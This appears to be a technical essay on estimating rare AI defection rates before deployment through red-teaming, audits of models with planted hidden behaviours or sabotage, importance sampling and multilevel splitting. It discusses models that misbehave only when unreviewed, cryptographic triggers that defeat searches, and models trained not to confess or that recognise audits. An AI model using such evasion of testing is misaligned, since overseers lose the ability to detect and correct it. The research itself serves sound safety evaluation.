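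A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, compared with 73 of Sol's. It found no cases in its most severe category, actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of flags in that category is below about one in 18,000 at 95% confidence, but this bound applies only to tasks like those in the replays.

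Researchers outside the AI companies rarely have recent conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In about 64% of comparisons between two models, the public data correctly predicted which would misbehave less. Researchers can also simulate the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) simulates customers talking to a company's service agent and checks the results against 1,000 real conversations. The simulated conversations ranked versions of the agent by failure rate more accurately than a simpler method did.

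Past conversations still leave gaps. The ChatGPT replays exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's API. If those uses involve inputs that never occur in the replayed chats, W is infinite for them and the results provide no bound. The same applies to new tools, which did not exist when the replayed chats took place.

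## How far does red-teaming reduce the number of tests?

A *red team* is a group of people, or an automated system, that searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves. It tests prompts that seem likely to cause a defection instead of drawing them from the deployment distribution. If the coding assistant defects once in 10,000 ordinary uses but once in 100 of the red team's prompts, testers need 299 tests instead of 29,956 for a 95% chance of catching a defection. But if the red team finds no defections, testers cannot tell from the results whether its prompts raised the defection rate.

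### A search as a test distribution

The Alignment Research Center suggests viewing a red team as a process that is more likely to produce some inputs than others. A team that usually finds nothing may still have a small chance of success on each attempt, which is the defection rate on the inputs it produces. If that rate is c times the deployment rate, p, the tester needs about 3/(c·p) clean tests instead of 3/p.

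The value of c depends on where the defections are. If the assistant defects only on payroll prompts and the team tests only malware requests, c is zero, and 300 ordinary prompts would be more useful than 30,000 of the team's. If a cryptographic trigger controls the defections, c is practically zero for any team that sees only outputs. When 299 red-team prompts produce no defections, the tester can rule out a rate of one in 100 on prompts of that kind, but can rule out one in 10,000 in deployment only if c is at least 100, which the tester has to establish in some other way.

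Jones and colleagues point out that optimised searches can also find failures too rare to occur in practice. A successful search proves that the model can defect, but the tester cannot estimate how often it would do so in deployment without reweighting the results. Searching for whole categories of prompts may help, because a developer can estimate how often users send prompts of a given kind. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a method that searches for categories of user queries, stated in ordinary language, that reliably make a model act out of character.

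*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues, which found prompts on which the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. The paper's own test prompts showed no sign of this behaviour. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. How strongly this suggests that the model lacks those tendencies depends on how likely the search was to find them if they existed.

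### When a failed search is evidence

Let q₁ be the chance that a search succeeds against a bad model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio after n independent failed searches as

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

A failed search is strong evidence of safety only if it would probably have succeeded against a bad model and would probably have failed against an acceptable one. Kaur calls the strength of this evidence *discrimination* and measures it in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is bad:

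κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed search has a likelihood ratio of one ninth, or 3.17 bits of evidence. Getting equally strong evidence from a fixed set of test prompts that the defection rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000 would take about 4,400 clean results. One search here means a whole campaign rather than a single prompt.

| Success against a bad model (q₁) | Success against an acceptable model (q₀) | Likelihood ratio after one failure | Bits |
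|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The attack success rate, which red teams often report, is therefore the wrong figure for judging a search. The first three searches in the table are equally successful against bad models, but the evidence from a failure ranges from 3.17 bits to none. The last search succeeds only a third as often, yet its failure provides almost as much evidence as the second one's, and its success provides far more. A success multiplies the odds that the model is bad by q₁/q₀, which is only 1.06 in the second row, whereas a single success in the last row would prove that the model is bad.

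Success rates are also hard to compare. Kaur notes that they depend on the search procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method as well as on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger compare success rates that measure different things.

Kane and colleagues provide a real example of tests that barely distinguish models with a hidden behaviour from models without one. They trained five versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as failing to warn users about obvious dangers, and five control versions without these behaviours. The behaviours appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. They applied ten adversarial prompting methods to all ten models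 and collected 100 answers from each model with each method. A judge found the behaviours at indistinguishable rates in the two groups, so the 10,000 answers provided almost no evidence about which models had been trained to misbehave.

### Measuring a team's detection rate

A developer can estimate q₁ by giving the red team models with planted defects and counting how many it catches. Kaur calls these models *positive controls* and observes that laboratories routinely build them but almost never report how often their searches find the defects. To estimate q₀, the developer must also give the team acceptable models, without revealing which are which.

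These estimates have the same sample-size problem as any other test. If a team catches all ten planted models, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. To show that the rate is at least 90%, it must catch 29 out of 29. To show that it wrongly accuses no more than 10% of acceptable models, it must also audit 29 acceptable models without a false alarm. A developer would therefore need 58 audits to support the values in Kaur's main example. These audits need doing only once for each search procedure, as long as the planted defects resemble the real ones. If the model under test recognises audits and the planted models do not, the measured detection rate will be too high.

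### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In March 2025, Anthropic described a blind exercise in which four teams investigated a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later studies have mostly used automated agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent identified the same model's hidden objective in 13% of its runs. It often fixated on its early ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%, which is about the chance that at least one of four independent runs would succeed.

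The same study tested two other agents. The first was told what behaviour to look for, and in 88% of runs it built tests that correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The second held hundreds of conversations in parallel without being told what to look for. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

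Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each behaviour. The four versions differed in how the model had learned the behaviour and how it had learned not to confess. An agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

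The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted model may therefore be far too high for another. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study measured detection but not false alarms. Several of the behaviours also appeared in ordinary answers, and the results provide little evidence about detecting defections as rare as one in 10,000.

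A smaller study did include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. Anthropic's automated red-teaming agent, Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who read Petri's reports and some of the transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

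Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but it was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts, many showing vaguer misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Testers looking for a rare defection should therefore check the worst results as well as the average.

The audit correctly judged three saboteurs and two benign models, but these results are statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the verdicts because some contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage. The audit caught models that blatantly sabotaged less than 1% of one set of coding sessions, which is still far more often than one in 10,000. Even if all 2,100 transcripts had come from a single model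 that defected in one in 10,000 of them, there would have been only about a 19% chance of seeing a defection.

Kane and colleagues tried to detect a suspected behaviour without finding its trigger. They briefly trained a model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only a small fraction of its adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily. When they let 5% of the parameters change, all five models whose planted behaviour the ten prompting methods had missed learned it faster than the controls did. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, training the same fraction produced 64% as much false reporting of code execution as full training did, but no angry outbursts or drug recommendations. This agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' search, and suggests that its failure to find the other two behaviours was some evidence of their absence. The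 auditor must still guess which behaviour to test for, and the method does not give a defection rate. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Dividing the budget

A developer should usually combine a search with ordinary tests, because the search may cover the wrong areas. Suppose the developer can test 30,000 answers and lists 20 areas where the assistant might defect, such as payroll, passwords or network settings. Prompts in only one of these areas raise the defection rate, to one in 100. The table gives the chance of catching the assistant if it defects in one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 answers in deployment.

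| Use of 30,000 answers | Rate 1 in 10,000 | Rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary prompts | 95% | 26% |
| 27,000 ordinary, 300 in each of 10 areas | 96.5% | 60% |
| 27,000 ordinary, 150 in each of 20 areas | 98.5% | 83% |
| The same, but the right area is not on the list | 93% | 24% |

Using a tenth of the budget on the search lowers the chance of detection by about two percentage points if the list is wrong, but more than triples the chance of catching the rarer defection if the list is right. Testing more areas is better here than testing one area more heavily, because the first 150 prompts in the right area have a 78% chance of success and another 150 add only 17 points. If the developer had good reason to suspect one area, that area would deserve more than an equal share of the prompts.

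Adding red teams helps less when they use the same methods, because they then share blind spots, much as repeated answers to one prompt share its features. Five independent teams, each with a 50% chance of finding a defection, would all miss it only 3% of the time. But suppose each team finds 90% of easy defections and 10% of hard ones, and half of all defections are easy and half are hard. Each team still has an average success rate of 50%, but all five now miss a defection 30% of the time.

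A tool that is worse on average can still be worth adding. In AuditBench, giving the agent Petri's transcripts lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. But the agent identified a planted tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. It identified a planted concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without. If runs were independent, two runs without the transcripts would find the deference 46% of the time and the animal welfare concern almost always. One run with the transcripts and one without would find them 74% and 97% of the time.

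A developer may also have to choose between a cheap red-teaming model and a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Jones and colleagues ran 100 to 1,000 queries from each of two models and used the results to forecast which would find the more dangerous prompt with the rest of the budget. Across 223 combinations of costs and budgets, the forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The cheaper model sometimes won because it could try ten times as many prompts.

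### The chance of finding something new

Once a search has found some failures, the tester can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 10,000 tests have revealed 12 kinds of failure, four of them only once, the estimate is 4/10,000, or one in 2,500. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

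To see why it works, let pᵢ be the chance that a test shows failure of kind i, and assume that each test shows at most one kind. After n tests, the chance that the next one shows an unseen kind is, on average,

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, whereas the expected probability of an unseen kind is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

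*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the method to *fuzzing*, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It compares new program behaviours to new species in a rainforest, where the number of species seen only once indicates how many remain unseen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets the estimate as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources would find a weakness the tester had missed. An estimate from an AI red team would likewise apply to further searching of the same kind, not to ordinary use, which could be quite different.

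If the tests have found no failures, the estimate is zero, which is useless. Suppose the coding assistant has one kind of defection, at a rate of one in 10,000, and the developer runs 1,000 ordinary tests. The estimate will be zero about 90% of the time and one in 1,000 about 9% of the time. Averaged over many such runs it is right, but no single run gives an estimate close to the true rate. Fuzzers avoid this problem by counting newly reached parts of the program instead of failures, and they treat the chance of reaching new code as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug.

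This limit can be very loose. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one test may reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, and the usual method counts each separately. In their example, the first test reaches 23 pieces, so the method estimates a probability of 23, though a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the tests that reach at least one piece of code no other test reaches. Across eight programs, this reduced the median error in the estimated chance of reaching new code to about a fifth. On four programs with known bugs, however, the average error was still about 40 to 350 times the true chance of finding a bug.

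When no piece of code has appeared exactly once, Lee and Böhme replace the count of zero with one, which gives an estimate of 1/n. This is a third of the rule-of-three bound, and n tests would miss a failure at that rate 37% of the time. The method is also harder to apply to language models, because they run largely the same code for every prompt. Testers would have to define kinds of behaviour to count instead, and the estimate would depend on how finely they divided them.

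The method also assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, but red teams and modern fuzzers change their inputs in response to what they find. Böhme (2018) found the estimates reasonably accurate for six programs despite this. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates were substantially too low for searches that learn as they go. The chance of finding a particular error rises during such a search, so the early results understate what later tests could find. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk seemed acceptable might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer.

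Lee and Böhme tested two corrections on adaptive searches of eight programs. One underestimated by an average factor of about 2,600, and the other, which included their own improvement, overestimated by an average factor of about 33. Overestimating is safer for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it could lead a red team to keep searching long after the risk had fallen to an acceptable level.

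## Can rare-event sampling measure rates that plain sampling misses?

*Rare-event sampling* makes defections more common during testing, as a red team does, and then corrects for the change to estimate the defection rate. In favourable cases, it can measure a rate of one in 10,000 with about 1,000 samples instead of a million, but it can also give a precise-looking estimate that is far too low. Most methods for language models hold the input fixed and sample different answers to it, so they help little when features of the input determine whether the model defects.

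### The cost of plain sampling

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and uses the share of defections as an estimate of the rate, p. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing it by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(n·p)) ≈ 1/√(n·p).

Estimating the rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected defections (n·p ≈ 100). That takes about a million tests for the coding assistant that defects once in 10,000 uses, and about 100 million for a rate of one in a million.

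Such an estimate will be within 10% of the true rate about two thirds of the time and within 20% about 95% of the time. Kalra and Paddock required 96 failures to be within 20% that often.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs from a distribution Q in which defections are more common than in the deployment distribution D. Each result then receives a weight, w(x) = D(x)/Q(x), which is small for inputs that the tester has made more common. The correction works because

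p = Σ D(x) · e(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · e(x),

where e(x) is the elicitation probability. The tester therefore estimates p as

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · hᵢ,

where hᵢ is 1 if test i showed a defection and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q gives some probability to every input on which the model can defect.

Suppose the coding assistant defects on 10% of payroll prompts and on nothing else, and that payroll prompts make up one in 1,000 uses. A tester who draws only payroll prompts weights each result by 0.001. About 90 of 900 tests will show a defection, so the estimated overall rate is 90 × 0.001/900, or one in 10,000. The relative error is √(0.9/(900 × 0.1)), which is 10%. Plain sampling would need about a million tests to reach the same precision.

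The ideal distribution would contain only defections, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would give p exactly. But a tester would have to know p to calculate that weight, so practical methods can only approximate the ideal.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Now suppose the assistant also defects on 10% of prompts about network settings, which make up four in 1,000 uses. Its true defection rate is then one in 2,000, but a tester who draws only payroll prompts will still estimate one in 10,000, with an apparent relative error of 10%. The tester could not detect the mistake from the results. With 90,000 payroll prompts, the apparent error would shrink to 1%, but the estimate would still be five times too low.

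The tester could guard against this by drawing half of the tests from payroll prompts and half from the deployment distribution, which keeps every weight below 2. If payroll prompts were the only problem, this design would need about 1,900 tests for a relative error of 10%, which is still a large saving. However, only the 950 ordinary tests help to find kinds of defection the tester did not suspect, such as defection on network settings. They have a 32% chance of including a network defection. If they include none, the estimate will still be about one in 10,000. If they include one, it will jump to about one in 870, more than twice the true rate.

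Importance sampling can still give a lower bound on the true rate. Its estimate is never negative, and on average it is no higher than the true rate, even if the sampler misses some kinds of defection. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate is 20 or more times the true rate is therefore at most 5%. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower bound at 95% confidence, whatever distribution the tester sampled from. It gives no similar upper bound, because the sampler may have missed most of the defections. To show that a rate is low, the tester needs a limit on the weights, which is the limit W on how much more common an input can be after release than in testing.

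### Altering the model instead of the prompts

A developer rarely knows the probability that users will send a particular prompt. The probability of an answer is much easier to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Importance sampling for language models has therefore mostly kept the prompt fixed and changed how answers are sampled. The tester samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

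The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues shows why this could be useful. It included three open models besides the two mentioned earlier. The table gives, for each model, the share of the 313 harmful requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, always the most probable token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
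| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers also affected which model looked safer. With few answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request.

They then altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and tuned the altered version on a tenth of the requests to keep the estimates stable. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts on small sets of leading questions, and it helped most where those behaviours were rare.

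This comparison left out every request that had drawn no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples. For Olmo 3 7B, that excluded about 82% of the requests. The check therefore covers only cases in which plain sampling had already found a harmful answer, and gives little support to much lower estimates. For example, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about belittling people was one in 200 billion. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimate for the same question was exactly zero, although one rewording had an estimated 14% chance of drawing a harmful answer. The earlier estimate of one in 8 million for Llama 3.1 8B's answers about xenophobia is also too low for 10,000 samples to confirm.

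In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer events whose probabilities they could check independently. They trained altered versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the events that were easiest to verify, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, 128 samples were typically enough for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is far too imprecise to measure a rate to within 10%, but precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

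The main difficulty is that the altered model must make every kind of defection more likely, and by similar factors. An answer's weight is a product over all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. A few answers with enormous weights can then determine the estimate. Yang and colleagues monitor how uneven the weights are during training and limit the alteration when the estimate becomes unstable. This monitoring can detect uneven weights among the answers that are sampled, but it can't detect a kind of defection that never appears in the sample.

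Both methods need access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who sees only answers cannot use them. They also measure only what the judge flags, so if the judge misses a particular kind of defection, it will miss it in the altered model's answers too.

### Searching over inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem of *low probability estimation* for language models. Given a model, an exactly specified distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, the tester must estimate how often the property occurs when it is too rare for plain sampling to measure. The models in the paper always chose the most probable next token, so each input gave the same output every time. The experiment therefore tested fully input-keyed behaviour, where all the randomness comes from the inputs.

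"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code, in which every token was independent of the others. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. For each model and distribution, the study ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would average less than one success even for the most common targets.

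Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target and then apply importance weights. The first treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.

Two other methods extrapolate from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, without needing an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target.

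The paper compares the methods using the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
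| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both searches beat plain sampling (top row) and the extrapolation methods. The random walk did best on the largest model, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more there. The errors were still large. A method would have a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were almost four times too low, or all about 11 times too high.

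Searching for inputs that produce a rare output has a theoretical weakness that extrapolation can avoid. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search will find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that don't need to find an example. Other researchers try to compute such probabilities from the model's weights, without sampling.

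### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It requires a score, s, that shows how close an output is to being a defection. The tester sets increasing levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K, the score at which an output counts as a defection. Since an output must pass every lower level to reach the last,

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

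At each level, the tester discards the samples below it, copies the rest until there are as many as before, and varies the copies at random without letting any fall below the level. A rate of one in 10,000 might be split into four steps, each with a 10% chance. With N samples per step, the relative error is about √(4 × 9/N) if the copies become fully independent. Reducing the error to 10% then takes 3,600 samples per step, or 14,400 in total, while plain sampling needs a million. For a rate of one in 100 million, eight steps would take 57,600 samples instead of 10 billion.

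Rare-event sampling needs fewer samples than plain sampling only if its score distinguishes answers that almost became defections from answers that never would have. Otherwise, there is no intermediate level to reach, and the tester has to wait for an event with a probability of one in 10,000, as in plain sampling.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to partly written answers. The model writes many answers to one prompt at once. At several checkpoints, the method groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that the groups are about equal in size but each keeps its total weight.

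For example, suppose two of 100 partial answers look risky. The method fills 50 places with copies of those two and 50 with answers from the other group. The risky group still has a total weight of 0.02, so each of its copies counts for 0.0004. If five of those copies end in defections and none of the other answers do, the estimate is 0.002, or one in 500.

Every token comes from the original model, so the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the partial answers. Liu and colleagues also point out that the tester can reuse the same answers if the definition of the rare event changes, whereas an altered model built for one definition may miss defections covered by another. Poor grouping can still make individual estimates unreliable. The method gives partial answers that look ordinary fewer places than plain sampling would, so it may miss a defection that starts from one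 of them.

### Zero estimates and the cost of underestimating

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried multilevel splitting on Wu and Hilton's models and inputs. They applied it to activations instead of text, because activations can change gradually. They scored each sample by the gap between the target token and the most likely other token. They used 2,000 samples and kept the highest-scoring 40% at each level, so reaching a probability of one in a billion would take about 23 levels.

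Parulekar and Liu found that the two input searches often found no input that produced the rarest targets, and so estimated those targets' probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. A tester who does not know the true rate cannot make that adjustment. Parulekar and Liu instead designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

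The table gives the four-layer model's average loss under two versions of this measure. The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Equal penalties | Heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Search, each position separately | 707 | 538,000 |
| Search by random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 28 | 4,547 |

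The searches do worst in Parulekar and Liu's comparison, although they did best in Wu and Hilton's. Much of the reversal is probably due to how the two comparisons treat estimates of zero, but Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the code that recombined activations. Their comparison is more realistic for a safety tester, because a failed search's estimate of zero would be dangerous if a developer took it as the defection rate.

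Recombining activations did best when underestimates carried a heavier penalty, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased overall but sometimes severely underestimated the rate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might therefore prefer recombining activations, even though it is less accurate on average. However, its estimates can still be too low, and its tendency to overestimate might not carry over to another model.

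Splitting's advantage under equal penalties was also uneven. Splitting roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model, and it did not always win after Parulekar and Liu removed the targets whose true probabilities were least certain. It was also much slower, taking about 408 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for recombination.

The method's underestimates seem to come mainly from an assumption about extreme activations. It varies its samples using a fitted distribution, which may not match the activations that real inputs produce. In a check on 12 difficult targets, a bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11. The distribution that Parulekar and Liu normally used, which makes extreme values more likely, gave estimates that low for one target, and an even more spread-out distribution did so for none. The result can depend heavily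 on how the tester models activations that are too rare to observe. Some sampled activations may also correspond to no possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification.

### A guaranteed lower bound

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer that is certain to hold, given the judge's definition of harm. The bound applies to one prompt, one model, a maximum answer length and fixed sampling settings, such as the temperature. The method treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. The model gives the probability of every branch, so the probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

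The method explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. When the judge classifies a partial answer as harmful, the method adds that answer's probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The counted branches don't overlap, so the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. Choosing branches poorly lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The calculation assumes that a harmful partial answer remains harmful however it continues, which would not be true if the judge classified answers that later corrected themselves as harmless.

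In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, answers were judged against a list of forbidden terms, and the budget was only 1,000 generated tokens. At a temperature of 1, the method proved that the probability of a forbidden answer was at least one in 2.4 million. Plain sampling with the same budget found no forbidden answers and gave a 95% upper bound of about 5%. The true probability could therefore lie anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

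The upper bound in this range is the standard Clopper–Pearson bound, so it depends on the number of ordinary samples. In principle, the tester could also get an upper bound from the tree by adding up the probabilities of complete, harmless answers. But those answers would have to cover more than 99.99% of the total probability to show that the chance of harm was below one in 10,000, and there are usually far too many plausible answers for that. The guarantee can therefore prove that a model is not perfectly safe on a particular prompt, but it cannot show that the model is safe enough.

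### If features of the input decide

A method that measures the elicitation probability of one input gives the defection rate only if all inputs are alike. Otherwise the tester must repeat the measurement on many inputs and average the results. Suppose rare-event sampling could reveal every tested input's elicitation probability exactly and at no cost. The relative error would then depend only on how much that probability varies between inputs, and the number of inputs needed for an error of 10% would be

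100 × (E[e(x)²]/p² − 1),

with a minimum of one. The table applies this to three assistants that all defect once in 10,000 uses.

| Inputs that can cause defection | Plain sampling, one answer per input | Exact elicitation probability for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, in 0.01% of answers | 1 million inputs | 1 input |
| 1 in 1,000, in 10% of answers | 1 million inputs | 100,000 inputs |
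| 1 in 10,000, in every answer | 1 million inputs | 1 million inputs |

For the assistant in the last row, the methods of Angell, Yang, Liu and Nazeri and their colleagues would not help, because a single ordinary answer already reveals whether an input causes defection. For the assistant in the middle row, knowing each input's exact probability of defection would reduce the number of inputs needed tenfold. But if measuring each probability took 500 answers, the tester would need 50 million answers, compared with a million for plain sampling. These methods are most useful when misbehaviour is rare mainly because of chance in how answers are sampled, or when the tester cares about a particular input. Angell and colleagues also used their method to extrapolate to unseen requests, but that requires the tested requests to be representative of the new ones.

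Searching over inputs is better suited to finding a trigger, provided that something guides the search. If a trigger consists of three words and each correct word slightly raises the model's score for defection, a search or multilevel splitting can find the words one at a time. This doesn't work if the score stays the same until all three words are present. Even on Wu and Hilton's small models, where nobody had hidden a trigger and the input distribution was known exactly, searches often found no inputs that produced the rarest targets. With a cryptographic trigger, they would almost always fail.

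Extrapolating from activations does not require the tester to find the trigger, but it assumes that defection is an extreme case of the variation seen on ordinary inputs. This is plausible for a token whose score is usually just too low to be chosen, but much less plausible for a trigger that activates a separate mechanism, because that mechanism might leave no trace in the activations on ordinary inputs. None of these experiments tested a deliberately hidden trigger.

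Importance sampling over inputs also requires the tester to know how common each tested input is in deployment. Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights, which is easy for their artificial distributions. For real prompts, a tester may know only the frequency of a broad category, as in the payroll example. The estimate will also omit triggers in categories that nobody thought to test.

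To catch a model that behaves well only in tests, Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet after release. This can make the rate that the tester must measure extremely low. If the trigger is a million times rarer in the wide distribution than after release, a tester who wants to rule out a defection rate of one in 10,000 after release would have to rule out a rate of one in 10 billion in the wide distribution. That is a tenth of the lowest probability in their experiments, where even the best methods were often wrong by large factors.

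## Can a small test set forecast failures at deployment scale?

Even if a tester could measure the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 inputs exactly, a deployed model would receive millions of others, and a few of them would probably have higher probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability in deployment by extrapolating from the highest ones in the test set. These forecasts are often useful when risk rises gradually from one input to the next, but they can fail completely when a rare trigger raises the probability of defection from almost zero to one.

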